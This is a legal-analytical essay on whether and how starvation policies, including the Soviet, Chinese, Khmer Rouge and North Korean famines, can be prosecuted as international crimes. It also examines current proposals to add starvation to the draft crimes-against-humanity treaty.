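His own account draws on two philosophers who asked why torture seems worse than some killings. In 1978 Henry Shue argued that a torturer attacks someone who is already defenceless and who has no real escape, since he can stop the torture only by betraying his ideals or his comrades. In 2005 David Sussman traced the wrong to how pain affects choice. A threat gives a person a reason to comply, which he can weigh against other reasons. A university can also weigh a threat, but it cannot be tortured because it cannot feel pain. Severe pain crowds out a person's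 other thoughts, so he must choose while his own body pushes him to give in. Sussman described this as a kind of forced self-betrayal.

Dannenbaum thinks hunger does the same thing to a whole population, in two ways:

- **Politically**, it erodes people's commitment to a cause, a government or their own homes. They may have been willing to endure almost anything for it, but the need to eat gradually takes over.
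- **Socially**, it narrows the circle of people they can care about. Neighbours stop sharing, and even love and friendship come under strain.

On this view, the slowness of starvation makes it worse, because hunger wears people down only as it builds up over time. The wrong is also complete before anyone gives in, because even people who hold out to the end have had to fight their own bodies. This helps to explain why the war crime requires neither a death nor a surrender.

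Dannenbaum calls this an analogy because a besieger has much less control over his victims than a jailer has. People inside the town decide how to share their food, and the besieger may not have planned the social damage.

The torture account explains coercive starvation better than the killing account does, but it is less useful when nobody is trying to change the victims' minds. An army that takes a village's grain to feed itself doesn't care whether the villagers keep their political convictions. Hunger may still destroy the villagers' bonds with one another, but a drought can do that too, so the social damage is a wrong only if somebody is responsible for it. Dannenbaum limits his argument mainly to starvation meant to force an enemy to change course, and thinks murder, extermination, forcible transfer and genocide capture the wrong in most other cases. Killing and torture therefore describe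 different wrongs, and a long blockade may involve both.

### DeFalco on harm that nobody notices

The legal scholar Randle DeFalco doubts that better definitions would be enough. In *Invisible Atrocities* (2022), he argues that people in international criminal justice tend to recognise atrocities by visible signs such as massacres, mass graves and overt cruelty. Slow, bureaucratic harm lacks these signs, so prosecutors may never investigate it, even when it kills more people and could fit the same legal definitions. In earlier work, DeFalco favoured treating famine as a means of committing existing crimes rather than creating a separate famine crime.

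Ethiopia offers some evidence that courts focus on direct killing rather than famine. After the Derg fell, an Ethiopian court tried Mengistu in his absence and convicted him of genocide in 2006. The case was mainly about the killing of political opponents, although the famine had caused far more deaths than many of the killings for which he was tried. In 2009, ICC judges likewise based their finding of extermination in Darfur on massacres rather than hunger.

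But massacres are also easier to prove than famine crimes, which gives prosecutors a reason other than bias to focus on them. A witness can describe a shooting, and a pathologist can identify the bullet. For a famine, a prosecutor needs mortality surveys, evidence about drought and prices, and proof of what a distant official knew. In the Khmer Rouge case, the trial court took the starvation seriously enough to convict, but appeal judges overturned the extermination finding because of a gap in the evidence. Bias and difficulty of proof can reinforce each other, since investigators who don't regard a famine as a possible crime won't collect the records that would prove it.

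The ICC's warrants over starvation in Gaza are some evidence that international prosecutors now notice slow harm. That evidence is limited because the hunger came during a war that people all over the world were watching. A famine in a closed country at peace would be a much better test of DeFalco's argument.

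## Famines caused by policies meant to serve a greater good

Two of the deadliest famines of the twentieth century happened in countries at peace, under governments that said they were building a richer and fairer society. Soviet leaders took peasants' grain to pay for factories, and Chinese leaders did much the same a generation later. No international court has examined either famine. Judges in Cambodia tried leaders of a regime that worked people to death on short rations in the name of a socialist revolution. The appeal judgments in those cases, from 2016 and 2022, are the best guide to how the law treats deadly policies meant to bring about a better future.

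### The Soviet Union, 1932–1933

The Soviet government wanted to industrialise within a few years, and grain was one of the few goods it could sell abroad to pay for machinery. From late 1929 it forced peasants into collective farms, which made their grain easier to collect. In August 1930 Joseph Stalin wrote to his colleague Vyacheslav Molotov that without a furious push to export grain, the country might not get its new metal and engineering works. The Soviet Union exported about 4.8 million tonnes of grain in 1930 and 5.2 million in 1931.

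The 1932 harvest was poor. The official figure was about 70 million tonnes, but most historians now put it between 50 and 60 million. The state took about 18.5 million tonnes, roughly a third, compared with nearly 23 million from the previous harvest. It exported 1.7 to 1.8 million tonnes in 1932 and about the same in 1933, although most of the 1933 exports came after the new harvest. At 200 kilograms of grain per person, the 1932 exports would have fed more than eight million people for a year.

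Most estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s range from 5 to 8 million, including roughly 3 to 5 million in Ukraine and more than a million in Kazakhstan, where the state had also taken the herders' animals.

Stalin knew about the hunger before the 1932 harvest. In June two leaders of the Ukrainian republic wrote to Moscow about starving districts, and Stalin wrote that month that some fertile parts of Ukraine were suffering famine. He blamed officials who had distributed the grain quotas badly. The government cut Ukraine's quota several times but kept collecting grain. In August it introduced the death penalty for stealing collective farm property, which could apply to a hungry person who cut a few ears of grain. That winter officials stopped all trade with villages that had missed their quotas and confiscated food other than grain from them. In January 1933 Stalin and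 Molotov ordered the police to keep peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. By mid-March the police had stopped about 220,000 people and sent most of them home.

Historians still disagree about whether Stalin intended to starve Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft conclude in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that he did not, and they report that the government released about 320,000 tonnes of grain as food relief between February and July 1933. Others see the measures of the winter of 1932–33 as an attack on Ukrainians as a nation. In January 2010 a court in Kyiv found Stalin and six other officials guilty of genocide, though none of them was alive to offer a defence.

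Whichever side is right, the road closures weaken the defence. Selling grain could pay for a factory, but stopping hungry people from travelling to find food raised no money. The government could say that it needed them for the spring sowing, but they couldn't sow if they had starved. In April 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about hunger and torture in his home district on the Don. Stalin sent food, but replied that the district's farmers were waging a "silent war" against the Soviet state. He seems to have thought the hunger was partly the farmers' own fault, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only an unfortunate result of industrialisation.

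### China, 1959–1961

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake British industry within about fifteen years. Officials merged farms into huge communes and sent millions of peasants to build dams and smelt steel in small furnaces. They competed to report record harvests. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real harvest was closer to 200 million.

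The 2010 draft of *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* puts the 1959 grain harvest at 13% below the previous year's, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. According to official Chinese statistics, the harvest was about 170 million tonnes, of which the state took 67 million, or 40%. It later sold some back to the villages, which reduced its share to about 28%. It also exported 4.2 million tonnes of grain in 1959 and 2.7 million in 1960.

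Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths. They find that rural people kept enough food, on average, to prevent a severe famine if it had been shared equally. Death rates varied greatly between regions, and only in the famine years were they higher where farmers grew more food per person.

Their explanation is that the state's procurement was both progressive and inflexible. Officials took a larger share from regions where they expected a larger harvest, and could not adjust the amount when the real harvest turned out smaller. A simplified example shows why this hurts productive regions most. Suppose planners want to leave everyone 250 kilograms of grain a year, so they set each region's quota at the expected harvest minus 250 kilograms per person. Then every harvest comes in 20% too low:

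| | Poorer region | Richer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 300 kg | 450 kg |
| Quota per person | 50 kg | 200 kg |
| Actual harvest per person | 240 kg | 360 kg |
| Left after the quota | 190 kg | 160 kg |

If *E* is the expected harvest per person and *s* is the share by which it falls short, people are left with 250 − *sE* kilograms. The whole loss comes out of their own food and, for a given *s*, is larger where *E* is larger. Such a system can starve a particular region without anyone intending it. Meng and colleagues conclude that the procurement policy contributed substantially to the deaths.

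False reports might help Mao's defence for the first few months, because he could say that he had relied on them. But in April 1959 he circulated a report that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. At a party meeting in Lushan that summer, defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap in a private letter. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists", which made it dangerous for others to report hunger. Grain procurement rose that autumn. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people in Henan province, around a million died. The leaders did not begin to relax their policies until late 1960, when they gave communes more freedom, and they imported grain in 1961.

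Another possible excuse for Mao and Stalin is their claim that peasants were hiding grain, as some certainly were. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact only if it negates the mental element of the crime. If an official sincerely believed that a village had grain buried under its floors, he did not know that taking the rest would kill anyone. That claim becomes harder to accept once search parties have dug up the floors and people are still dying. A leader who punishes people for bringing him bad news also can't easily claim an honest mistake, though an ICC prosecutor would still have to prove that he knew what was happening.

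Neither leader could have faced the ICC, which can only try crimes committed since July 2002. But both governments were at least reckless on Marcus's scale of famine crimes.

### Cambodia and the aim of revolution

The Khmer Rouge, formally the Communist Party of Kampuchea, ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 to 6 January 1979. They abolished money and private property, emptied the towns and put the population to work in farming cooperatives and on dams and airfields. Just Security's *A Long Time Coming* estimates that executions, as well as hunger and disease, caused around two million excess deaths, a fifth to a quarter of the population.

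The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), which had both Cambodian and international judges, tried two of the surviving leaders together. Nuon Chea ranked second to Pol Pot in the party. Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had a doctorate in economics from the University of Paris. The judges split their case into two trials. Case 002/01 covered the evacuation of the capital, Phnom Penh, later transfers of people within the country, and a mass execution. Case 002/02 covered, among other things, the cooperatives, worksites and prisons, forced marriage and genocide. The Supreme Court Chamber, which heard the appeals, ruled on the first case in 2016 and the second in 2022. Nuon Chea had died in 2019, so the 2022 judgment concerns only Khieu Samphan.

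The judges convicted the men mainly through the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, which makes people who share a criminal plan responsible for the crimes it involves. The trial judges had described the plan as a rapid socialist revolution through a "great leap forward", and accepted that this aim was not criminal in itself. The defence therefore argued that a person who only supports a lawful political plan has not joined a criminal one.

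According to the ECCC's *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement* (2016), the appeal judges agreed that the shared plan must be criminal and found that it was. A plan can "amount to" a crime that is one of its main objectives, or "involve" a crime that is only a means to a further aim. The Khmer Rouge leaders forcibly moved people to bring about their revolution, so their plan was criminal even though a socialist society was a lawful goal.

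The judges did not require the planners to want the crimes. They compared the planners to a gang that agrees to burgle a house and to use deadly force if anyone resists. The burglars would prefer no resistance, but if they kill somebody, the murder is part of their plan.

Khieu Samphan repeated his argument in the second appeal. Ciorciari's *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* reproduces much of the judges' answer. They accepted that revolutions could conceivably benefit society without bloodshed, but "this was not one of them". They also wrote that a plan may be political at its core and still be carried out by criminal means.

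A prosecutor must prove that the planners recognised that their plan would or might require killing and went ahead anyway, but need not prove that the better future they promised was a lie. A government does not join a criminal enterprise merely because its sincere reform causes deaths. The trial judges in the first case had asked whether the revolution "resulted in" crimes, but the appeal judges rejected this test as too broad.

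### Why murder succeeded and extermination failed

In April 1975 Khmer Rouge troops forced at least two million people out of Phnom Penh with no warning, in the hottest part of the year. Between 1975 and 1977 the regime moved another 300,000 to 400,000 people around the country without enough food, water or medicine. In 2014 the trial judges found that the deaths in both movements amounted to extermination. The appeal judges reversed both findings in 2016.

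One reason for the reversal was insufficient evidence. A prosecutor must prove individual deaths beyond reasonable doubt, and the appeal judges thought that only a fairly small number met this standard. They could not infer killing on a massive scale from these deaths. International Crimes Database's *Case 002/01* attributes the reversal partly to a shortage of witnesses on key facts. The other reason was that the trial judges had accepted *dolus eventualis* as the mental element, which means that the leaders foresaw deaths as a possible result and accepted them. The appeal judges held that this was enough for murder, but that extermination required direct intent to kill on a large scale.

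The indictment in the second case also treated deaths at the cooperatives and worksites as extermination, but the judges again convicted for murder instead. In 2018 the trial judges held Khieu Samphan responsible for aiding these murders, and in 2022 the appeal judges held that he had committed them through the joint enterprise.

| Deaths | Extermination | Murder |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation of Phnom Penh, April 1975 | Appeal judges reversed the conviction | Conviction stands |
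| Forced transfers, 1975–1977 | Appeal judges reversed the conviction | Appeal judges convicted |
| Execution of at least 250 soldiers and officials at Tuol Po Chrey, April 1975 | The killings qualified, but neither man was responsible | Neither man was responsible |
| Hunger, illness and exhaustion at cooperatives and worksites, 1975–1979 | No conviction | Conviction stands |

The executions of soldiers at Tuol Po Chrey are a useful comparison. Nobody doubted that the killers intended to kill on a large scale, and the number of deaths was enough for extermination. The leaders' convictions were reversed because the evidence did not show that they already had a policy of killing all such soldiers in April 1975. Karnavas notes in *Sketches of the ECCC Supreme Court Chamber's Judgement in Case 002/01* that the reversal covered murder and persecution there as well as extermination. In the second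 case, Khieu Samphan's conviction for extermination survived the appeal, on facts that included the killing of ethnic Vietnamese. The trial judges had found from his own words and actions that he had "direct intent to kill, on a large scale".

The charge of extermination therefore succeeded for the executions but failed for the deaths from starvation. This result supports the view that extermination requires an aim to destroy less strongly than it seems to, because the judges used "direct intent" broadly. In a passage on murder that Ciorciari reproduces, they applied the term both to someone whose objective is death and to someone who is aware that death "would be the certain result". Other lawyers call the second state of mind oblique intent. If the same definition applies to extermination, which is the natural reading, a leader who was certain of mass deaths could be guilty of it even if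 he regretted them. The starvation charges failed because the judges found only that the leaders had accepted a risk of deaths, and because the prosecutors proved too few deaths.

The defence also argued that many of the people who died on the road from Phnom Penh would have died anyway, and that the deaths did not exceed the normal mortality rate. The judges rejected this because a wrongdoer must take his victim as he finds him. If soldiers march a man out of hospital and he dies by the roadside, his existing illness is not a defence.

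### What Khieu Samphan knew

Khieu Samphan said that war damage and other factors outside the regime's control had caused the food shortages, and that nobody could separate the effects of those factors from the effects of the regime's efforts to rebuild the country. The judges accepted that outside factors may have contributed, but found that the authorities kept the conditions in place long after the effects were visible. They inferred from this that the authorities either knew that deaths were likely or accepted the possibility. They added that a food shortage could not explain deaths from overwork.

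As evidence of what he personally knew, they relied on the 16 recorded meetings of the party's top committee that he attended, his work in the office that received reports from the provinces, and his own account, given after the regime fell, of people who had to work without food though they could barely walk. He had nevertheless kept urging the population to work collectively in fields and factories.

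This conviction would have been harder to obtain at the ICC, where accepting a risk of death is not enough for murder. The 2022 judges wrote that the ICC's rule does not codify customary law. But a man who has watched starving people forced to work, and who supports another season of it, knows that further deaths are more than a possibility, and a prosecutor could argue that he was virtually certain of them.

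### The UN inquiry on North Korea

North Korea's famine of the 1990s followed the loss of Soviet aid, years of failed farm policy and severe floods. Most estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about three million. The government told its people they were on an "Arduous March" and that national independence required hardship.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) describes a North Korean state that obstructed aid, used food to control the population and put military spending first even while people starved. The inquiry found crimes against humanity, including "the inhumane act of knowingly causing prolonged starvation", as the United Nations reported at the time. *U.N. Commission finds North Korea committed crimes against humanity* (2014), a post on the campaigning website freekorea.us, notes that the inquiry's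 longer report also analyses the famine as extermination.

Because the phrase about prolonged starvation includes the word "knowingly", the inquiry did not need to show that the leaders wanted people to starve. The phrase also covers people who survived, whom the crime of extermination does not. However, the inquiry was looking only for reasonable grounds, and North Korea refused to cooperate, so nobody tested the evidence as a defence lawyer would have. The case is easier than the Soviet or Chinese one in one respect, because the inquiry thought that the food policies served to preserve the political system, which few people outside the leadership would call a greater good.

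### Good purpose as a motive and as evidence

A good purpose does not excuse an international crime. None of the definitions makes an exception for people who kill to reduce poverty, and the judges who tried Khmer Rouge leaders did not ask whether a successful revolution would have justified the deaths. A court could hardly have answered that question, because it would have had to weigh villagers' deaths against benefits that had not yet arrived. If anyone had made that comparison in advance, it would have been the person who wanted the policy.

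A good purpose can be important evidence that the accused did not seek the deaths. This evidence helps the defence most against a charge of genocide, and it may also help against extermination if "calculated" means that destruction must be the aim. It helps much less if knowledge is enough, because a planner whose aim was to build steelworks could still have known how many people would starve.

The same evidence can also convict him, because a memorandum that weighs 40,000 deaths against twenty years of economic growth proves that its author expected the deaths. More careful calculations make it harder for officials to claim they did not know people would die.

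A leader's recorded words can be easy to misread. At a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, Mao said that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Frank Dikötter took this as a remark about the famine. Others who have studied the record think Mao was speaking figuratively about cancelling half of China's industrial projects so that the rest could have enough materials. A judge would need to read the whole discussion before treating the sentence as a confession.

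### Duress and necessity in article 31(1)(d)

The closest thing to a greater-good defence in the Rome Statute is article 31(1)(d), which combines duress with necessity. It requires:

- a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else
- a source for the threat, either other people or circumstances beyond the accused's control
- conduct that the threat caused, and that was a necessary and reasonable way to avoid it
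- no intention to cause a greater harm than the one the accused wanted to avoid.

The last condition allows some comparison of harms. Suppose a flood cuts off a town of 10,000 people who have food for three days. The governor takes half the grain from nearby villages, leaving 1,000 people hungry until relief arrives in a month. If he had no other supply, he has a serious defence, because he is protecting people from an existing danger and does not intend the villagers to suffer more than the townspeople would have without the grain.

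Someone who seizes grain and sells it to build a hospital cannot rely on duress, even if the hospital will save 20,000 lives over the next generation. Duress requires that the seizure be necessary to avert an imminent threat, and none of the hospital's future patients faces such a threat. The number of people he expects to save does not change this requirement. In the case of Dominic Ongwen, ICC trial judges held in 2021 that an abstract danger, or a raised probability of one, is not enough for duress.

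Soviet leaders had a better version of the argument. In February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years later, and Soviet industry was essential to its defeat. But a war ten years away is not an imminent threat, even if the forecast is accurate. It would also be hard to show that starving the countryside was necessary. The government had accepted foreign food aid in the famine of 1921–1922, but in 1933 it denied that there was a famine and kept exporting grain.

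A Soviet official could say that he took the grain to feed hungry city workers, and most of the grain did stay in the country. This case is closer to the flood, because both the workers and the peasants needed food immediately. This defense might protect a local official with too little grain for both groups, but it would not protect the leaders whose own policies had caused much of the shortage, because the circumstances were not beyond their control.

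Judges can still consider pressure at sentencing, even if it falls short of a full defence. At the ECCC, however, Khieu Samphan received life imprisonment in both trials, and the appeal judges treated the two terms as a single life sentence.

### Does every budget cost lives?

A government cannot fund everything that would save a life, and a health minister knows that some people will die as a result. If the minister is innocent, a planner who starves a village for a larger benefit can argue that he did the same thing.

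Suppose a minister has enough money for either a vaccination programme that will save 2,000 children or a heart unit that will save 300 adults. She funds the vaccines, knowing that about 300 heart patients will die. In another country, a planner sends soldiers to take the whole harvest of a district of 50,000 people. He sells it to buy hospital equipment that will save 20,000 lives, knowing that 5,000 villagers will starve. Both save more people than they lose, and neither wants anyone to die.

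The mental element doesn't distinguish the planner from the minister very well. If accepting a risk of death is enough, as it was in the Cambodian trials, both meet the standard. The ICC requires virtual certainty. The planner is virtually certain that some villagers will die, but the minister may be just as certain that some heart patients will. A prosecutor who relied only on what officials knew would therefore struggle to explain why health ministers aren't suspects too.

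The minister's and the planner's acts are different, however. Heart disease kills the minister's patients, and she would have had to leave some people untreated whatever she chose. The villagers had enough to eat until the soldiers came. The planner could have avoided all of their deaths by leaving the grain where it was, though he would then have had to find another way to pay for the equipment. His plan also works only by taking their food, which makes it much easier to call it an attack on them. The Cambodian judges similarly pointed to control, threats, fear and discrimination as well as hunger, in places where people could not leave to look for food.

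These differences do not always occur together. If the minister closes a dialysis unit to pay for the vaccines, her decision is closer to the planner's, because she takes away treatment that keeps particular patients alive. She probably still isn't attacking anybody, especially if she tries to find the patients places elsewhere. The planner's decision is closer to hers if the planner takes only a tenth of the harvest in a good year. This may slightly increase the number of poor families who fall ill and die, but it is an ordinary tax that leaves the villagers with enough food.

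When Chinese officials set a quota before the harvest, they could reasonably see it as a tax on an expected surplus. After the harvest failed, collecting the same quota took food that villagers needed to survive. Setting the quota might not have been a crime, but the case for criminal responsibility is stronger against officials who knew how little food was left and still sent out the collectors.

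## Proposals to make starvation a crime against humanity in its own right

Genocide and war crimes have treaties that oblige states to prosecute them, but no general treaty does this for crimes against humanity. In 2019 the International Law Commission proposed one. Its draft articles would oblige each state that joins to make crimes against humanity offences in its own law, and to prosecute or extradite any suspect it finds on its territory. The treaty would have no court of its own. Governments are now negotiating it. Mexico, Palestine and a group of international lawyers want it to name starvation as a separate crime against humanity.

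### The negotiations

The Commission's definition of crimes against humanity follows the Rome Statute, so the draft lists extermination but not starvation. According to a United Nations record, the Commission wanted a text that was "effective and likely acceptable to States". Leila Sadat, who chairs the American Branch's study group, writes in the collected papers of the ABILA Study Group (2026) that the Commission never considered proposals for additional crimes on their merits. If she is right, the Commission left starvation out to match the Statute, and the omission is not evidence that anyone rejected the idea.

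The General Assembly set the timetable in December 2024, in Resolution 79/122:

- **19 to 30 January 2026:** a preparatory committee held its first session, with a working group on the draft.
- **30 April 2026:** governments had to submit amendments by this date if they wanted them in the compiled text, which will be the basis for negotiation.
- **12 to 15 April 2027:** the committee will meet again to prepare that text and recommend rules of procedure, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Committee* page.
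- **2028 and 2029:** a conference will negotiate the treaty itself, for three weeks each year, as the International Commission of Jurists (2026) explains.

Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) lists starvation among the crimes that speakers in January wanted to add to the treaty, along with forced marriage, the slave trade and environmental harm. Germany and Liechtenstein supported the treaty but seemed reluctant to add any crimes. It is hard to tell who spoke for or against adding starvation, because the working group met in private. Smyth (2026), in *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*, recalls an understanding that the chair would not summarise the discussion.

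### The American Branch's two tests

ABILA published its proposal in November 2025. The drafting subgroup, which Tom Dannenbaum chaired, defined starvation as "depriving persons of objects indispensable to survival". The definition mentions in particular food, safe water and the systems that produce, maintain or distribute them. The deprivation must also meet one of two tests:

- it is "calculated to deny" people the "sustenance value" of these things, or
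- it "would be expected to cause or exacerbate" acute malnutrition among the people affected.

Under either test, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone went hungry, let alone that anyone died, which extermination requires. A general who burned a province's grain to leave its people with nothing to eat would have committed the crime even if relief arrived the next day. ABILA argues that guilt should not depend on the harm a prosecutor can prove, because starvation works slowly and its effects are hard to trace.

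The first test borrows the word "calculated" from the definition of extermination. Even if the word means that the perpetrator must have an aim, he need only aim to deny people sustenance, whereas extermination would require him to aim to destroy part of a population. A ruler who withholds food to force a province to obey him would meet the test, even if he hoped everyone would survive.

A ruler who takes the same food to sell abroad is a harder case, because he wants to make money rather than starve people. The second test would cover him if his plan would be expected to leave people acutely malnourished. This test is the proposal's most important departure from the crime of extermination, because it makes the long dispute about aim and knowledge largely irrelevant.

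The second test doesn't specify who must expect the malnutrition. ABILA's explanatory note refers to "the mens rea thresholds ordinarily applicable to foreseeable consequences", but those thresholds differ between courts. The ICC requires virtual certainty, while German courts require only that the accused accepted the risk. The draft articles have no counterpart to article 30 of the Rome Statute, so national courts would probably apply their own rules.

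Read literally, the test could cover an official who never thought about the result, if a sensible person in his position would have foreseen it. That would be harsher than Marcus's proposal for a reckless famine crime, which requires the official to have ignored evidence. A careless official would rarely be guilty, because he would still have to know about the wider attack on civilians. But a criminal definition should make the required mental state explicit. The drafters could do this by requiring that the perpetrator knew malnutrition would follow.

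"Exacerbate" also needs a threshold. In a district where 12% of children are already acutely malnourished, almost anything that raises food prices could be expected to worsen malnutrition. The definition does not distinguish between a rise to 13% and a rise to 30%.

The crime of extermination expressly covers depriving people of medicine, but ABILA's definition does not mention it. Medicine may count as an object indispensable to survival, because the list is open-ended. It is much less clear that insulin has a "sustenance value", and closing a dialysis unit does not cause malnutrition. An official who cut off a province's medicine might therefore fall outside both tests.

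The wording could also narrow the crime of extermination. If the second test covers foreseen results, a defence lawyer could argue that "calculated" in the first test must require an aim, not just foresight. The lawyer could then argue that the word must have the same meaning for extermination because it appears in the same article. The drafters could avoid this by using a word other than "calculated".

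In March 2026 the ABILA Study Group (2026) published consolidated amendments that left the starvation wording unchanged but added "omissions" to several other articles, including the one on national criminal law. This addition would help prosecute someone who kept full grain stores locked, although the definition of starvation itself refers only to "depriving".

### Precedents from the 1940s to the 1960s

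ABILA argues that the idea is old. Its earliest example is from 1949, when the UN was working out the legal principles behind the Nuremberg judgment. In a memorandum on the trial, UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked a rhetorical question about deprivation as an "inhumane act". The question shows that he found the idea plausible, but it did not settle the matter.

Israel's Nazis and Nazi Collaborators (Punishment) Law of 1950 is better evidence, because it listed starvation as a crime against humanity in its own right. In 1961, the Jerusalem District Court convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, under this law. Its findings included the severe shortage of calories in the Warsaw and Vilna ghettos. On appeal in 1962, the Supreme Court of Israel held that the crimes in the 1950 law had "always borne the stamp of international crimes".

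These judgments show that a court can apply a separate crime of starvation without difficulty, but they are weaker evidence of a general rule. The law was one country's response to the Nazi period, and the Supreme Court was describing all the crimes in it, not starvation in particular. Intent was also easy to establish in the ghettos, because the people who starved the inmates belonged to a state that was exterminating them. Eichmann's conviction is therefore little help in judging an official who starves people but doesn't want them dead.

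### Mexico and Palestine

ABILA is a private body, so its text has no formal place in the negotiations unless a government submits it. The joint amendment from Mexico and the State of Palestine also adds "starvation" to the list of crimes, but defines it differently, as "depriving, destroying, removing, denying access to, or rendering useless" objects that a civilian population needs to survive. Its examples include food, medicine, shelter, farmland, livestock and irrigation works. Blocking relief supplies is one way to commit the crime. The definition applies "whatever the motive", including starving civilians out or making them move away.

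Much of this wording comes from article 54 of Protocol I, where the phrase about motive applies only to an army that acts for the specific purpose of denying people sustenance. Mexico and Palestine kept the phrase but removed the requirement that the perpetrator act for that purpose.

The definition then contains no mental element of its own, whereas the definitions of extermination, torture and persecution all include "intentional". This omission does not show that the drafters wanted a lower standard, although a prosecutor could argue otherwise. The draft articles also list murder without the word "intentional", and nobody thinks that they cover accidental deaths. The general part of the definition also requires knowledge of the attack.

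A court would most likely require that the accused meant to take or destroy the objects and knew that civilians depended on them. It would not have to consider whether he expected the civilians to go hungry, because hunger is not part of the definition. A planner who emptied a valley's grain stores to pay for a steelworks could not defend himself by saying that he regretted the villagers' hunger or thought a charity might feed them.

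The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "indispensable". If farmland always counts, an official who takes an orchard could meet the definition even if the owners have plenty of other food. If the court asks whether the owners could manage without the orchard, the crime becomes much narrower. The second reading is better, because an object that people can easily replace is not indispensable to their survival. It is also close to Khan's proposal that investigators check for realistic substitutes.

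The table compares the three definitions. It assumes that the official knowingly takes part in an attack on a civilian population, and that knowledge is a sufficient mental state for the crime of extermination.

| What the official does | Extermination | American Branch | Mexico and Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns a village's food to make it submit, but aid arrives before anyone falls ill | No | Yes, under the first test | Yes |
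| Exports a district's grain, knowing that children will become acutely malnourished, and none of them dies | No | Yes, under the second test | Yes |
| Cuts off medicine, knowing that many patients will die, and they do | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Takes an orchard from villagers who have other food | No | No | Only if farmland always counts |

The State of Palestine also made its own submission, which repeats the joint definition and adds safe water, shelter, forcible displacement and measures to prevent births to the definition of extermination. It keeps the word "calculated", so the argument about that word would continue.

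Mexico's separate submission doesn't add starvation to the list of crimes. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, a survey of the amendments, lists it as a second starvation proposal because its definition of extermination includes depriving people of access to food and medicine. But that wording has been in the Rome Statute since 1998, and Mexico reproduces it unchanged.

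### Overlap with existing crimes

The simplest objection is that the existing crimes are enough. Kearney argues for using them and begins by quoting the writer Charles Kenny, who already calls widespread starvation a crime against humanity for which leaders should stand trial at the ICC. ABILA itself accepts that a prosecutor could charge starvation as an "other inhumane act". A new crime could also do harm, since a defendant at the ICC might argue that states would not have added starvation to the convention if the same list in the Rome Statute already covered it.

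ABILA replies that a named crime would guide officials and make prosecutors and judges less hesitant. This is plausible, because a national judge may be unwilling to imprison someone under a phrase as vague as "other inhumane acts". ABILA also notes that each of the other crimes leaves out some victims. Its 2025 argument that most people facing a food crisis live outside armed conflict is out of date, because in the 2026 figures more than half were in countries where conflict was the main cause.

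The best reply to supporters of the status quo is that the negotiations could weaken the clause on other inhumane acts, which they rely on to protect people who survive starvation. Raman reports that only China and Brazil proposed cuts to the definition of crimes against humanity, and that both targeted this clause. If China and Brazil succeed, existing crimes will overlap less with starvation, and the case for naming it as a separate crime will be much stronger.

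Listing starvation would also mean that a policy of starving people could itself be the attack on a civilian population that the definition requires, since such an attack consists of listed acts. This would be true even if nobody died, and judges would not have to stretch the residual clause to cover starvation. Starvation could also be the connected crime that persecution requires, for instance if a government gave ration cards only to ruling-party members and could expect everyone else to become acutely malnourished.

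### Sanctions and economic policy

The objection about scope is more serious. Governments cut food subsidies, ban grain exports and impose sanctions, and they can often expect some people to eat less as a result. The convention would leave prosecutions to dozens of national courts, and under the draft a state could arrest a visiting foreign official. A government might reasonably worry that an unfriendly state would put its finance minister on trial for such a policy.

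Some states openly want to criminalise sanctions. At the Rome conference, Cuba (1998) proposed to include economic blockades among other inhumane acts if they intentionally caused great suffering, but the final Statute doesn't mention economic blockades. In 2026 Cuba went further and proposed a separate crime of "unilateral coercive measures". It would cover any unilateral act by one state against another that leads to hunger and deprives people of essential supplies, "regardless of the motive". The new proposal omits the word "intentionally". Iran's proposal would list imposing or applying such measures as a crime and doesn't mention hunger.

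The starvation proposals don't go that far, but ABILA's second test would make sanctions cases easier to bring. Venezuela's complaint about American sanctions failed at the ICC for lack of evidence of causation and intent. Under this test, a prosecutor would still have to show that the sanctions deprived people of food, but not that malnutrition followed or that anyone wanted it.

Both proposals keep the main safeguard, which is the requirement of an attack directed against civilians. It would protect a ministry that ends a bread subsidy to reduce its deficit. It might not protect a government that embargoes all food to make hungry people overthrow their rulers, but the existing crimes might already cover that.

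This reply is strong for ordinary budgets but weaker for sanctions, because lawyers disagree about who the target is when a government puts pressure on a whole economy. The American Branch's own proposal on environmental destruction suggests a solution, since it covers only destruction "as a means of harming any civilian population". A similar phrase in the second test would exclude most economic policy, but it would also exclude the grain exporter, who takes the food for money and doesn't use hunger as a means to anything. Requiring knowledge would be a better compromise.

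### Can governments agree on it?

The last objection is political. ICC members already support the Rome Statute's list, and every addition gives hesitant governments another reason not to join the treaty, which would do little for hungry people if few states joined. In January Singapore urged governments to adopt the results by consensus. Israel (2023) had earlier asked for a definition that as many states as possible could accept, though it doubted that copying the Rome Statute word for word would attract states outside the Court.

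Supporters of a broader treaty answer that it makes no sense to give up proposals before the bargaining starts. Raman quotes a warning by Christine Ryan, Richard Dicker and Akshaya Kumar that excessive caution "risks pointless concessions". Full consensus may be impossible anyway, since Russia dissociated itself from the resolution that began the process. Some opposition to new crimes also seems flexible. Germany was reluctant in January but had proposed adding forced marriage and the slave trade by the end of April.

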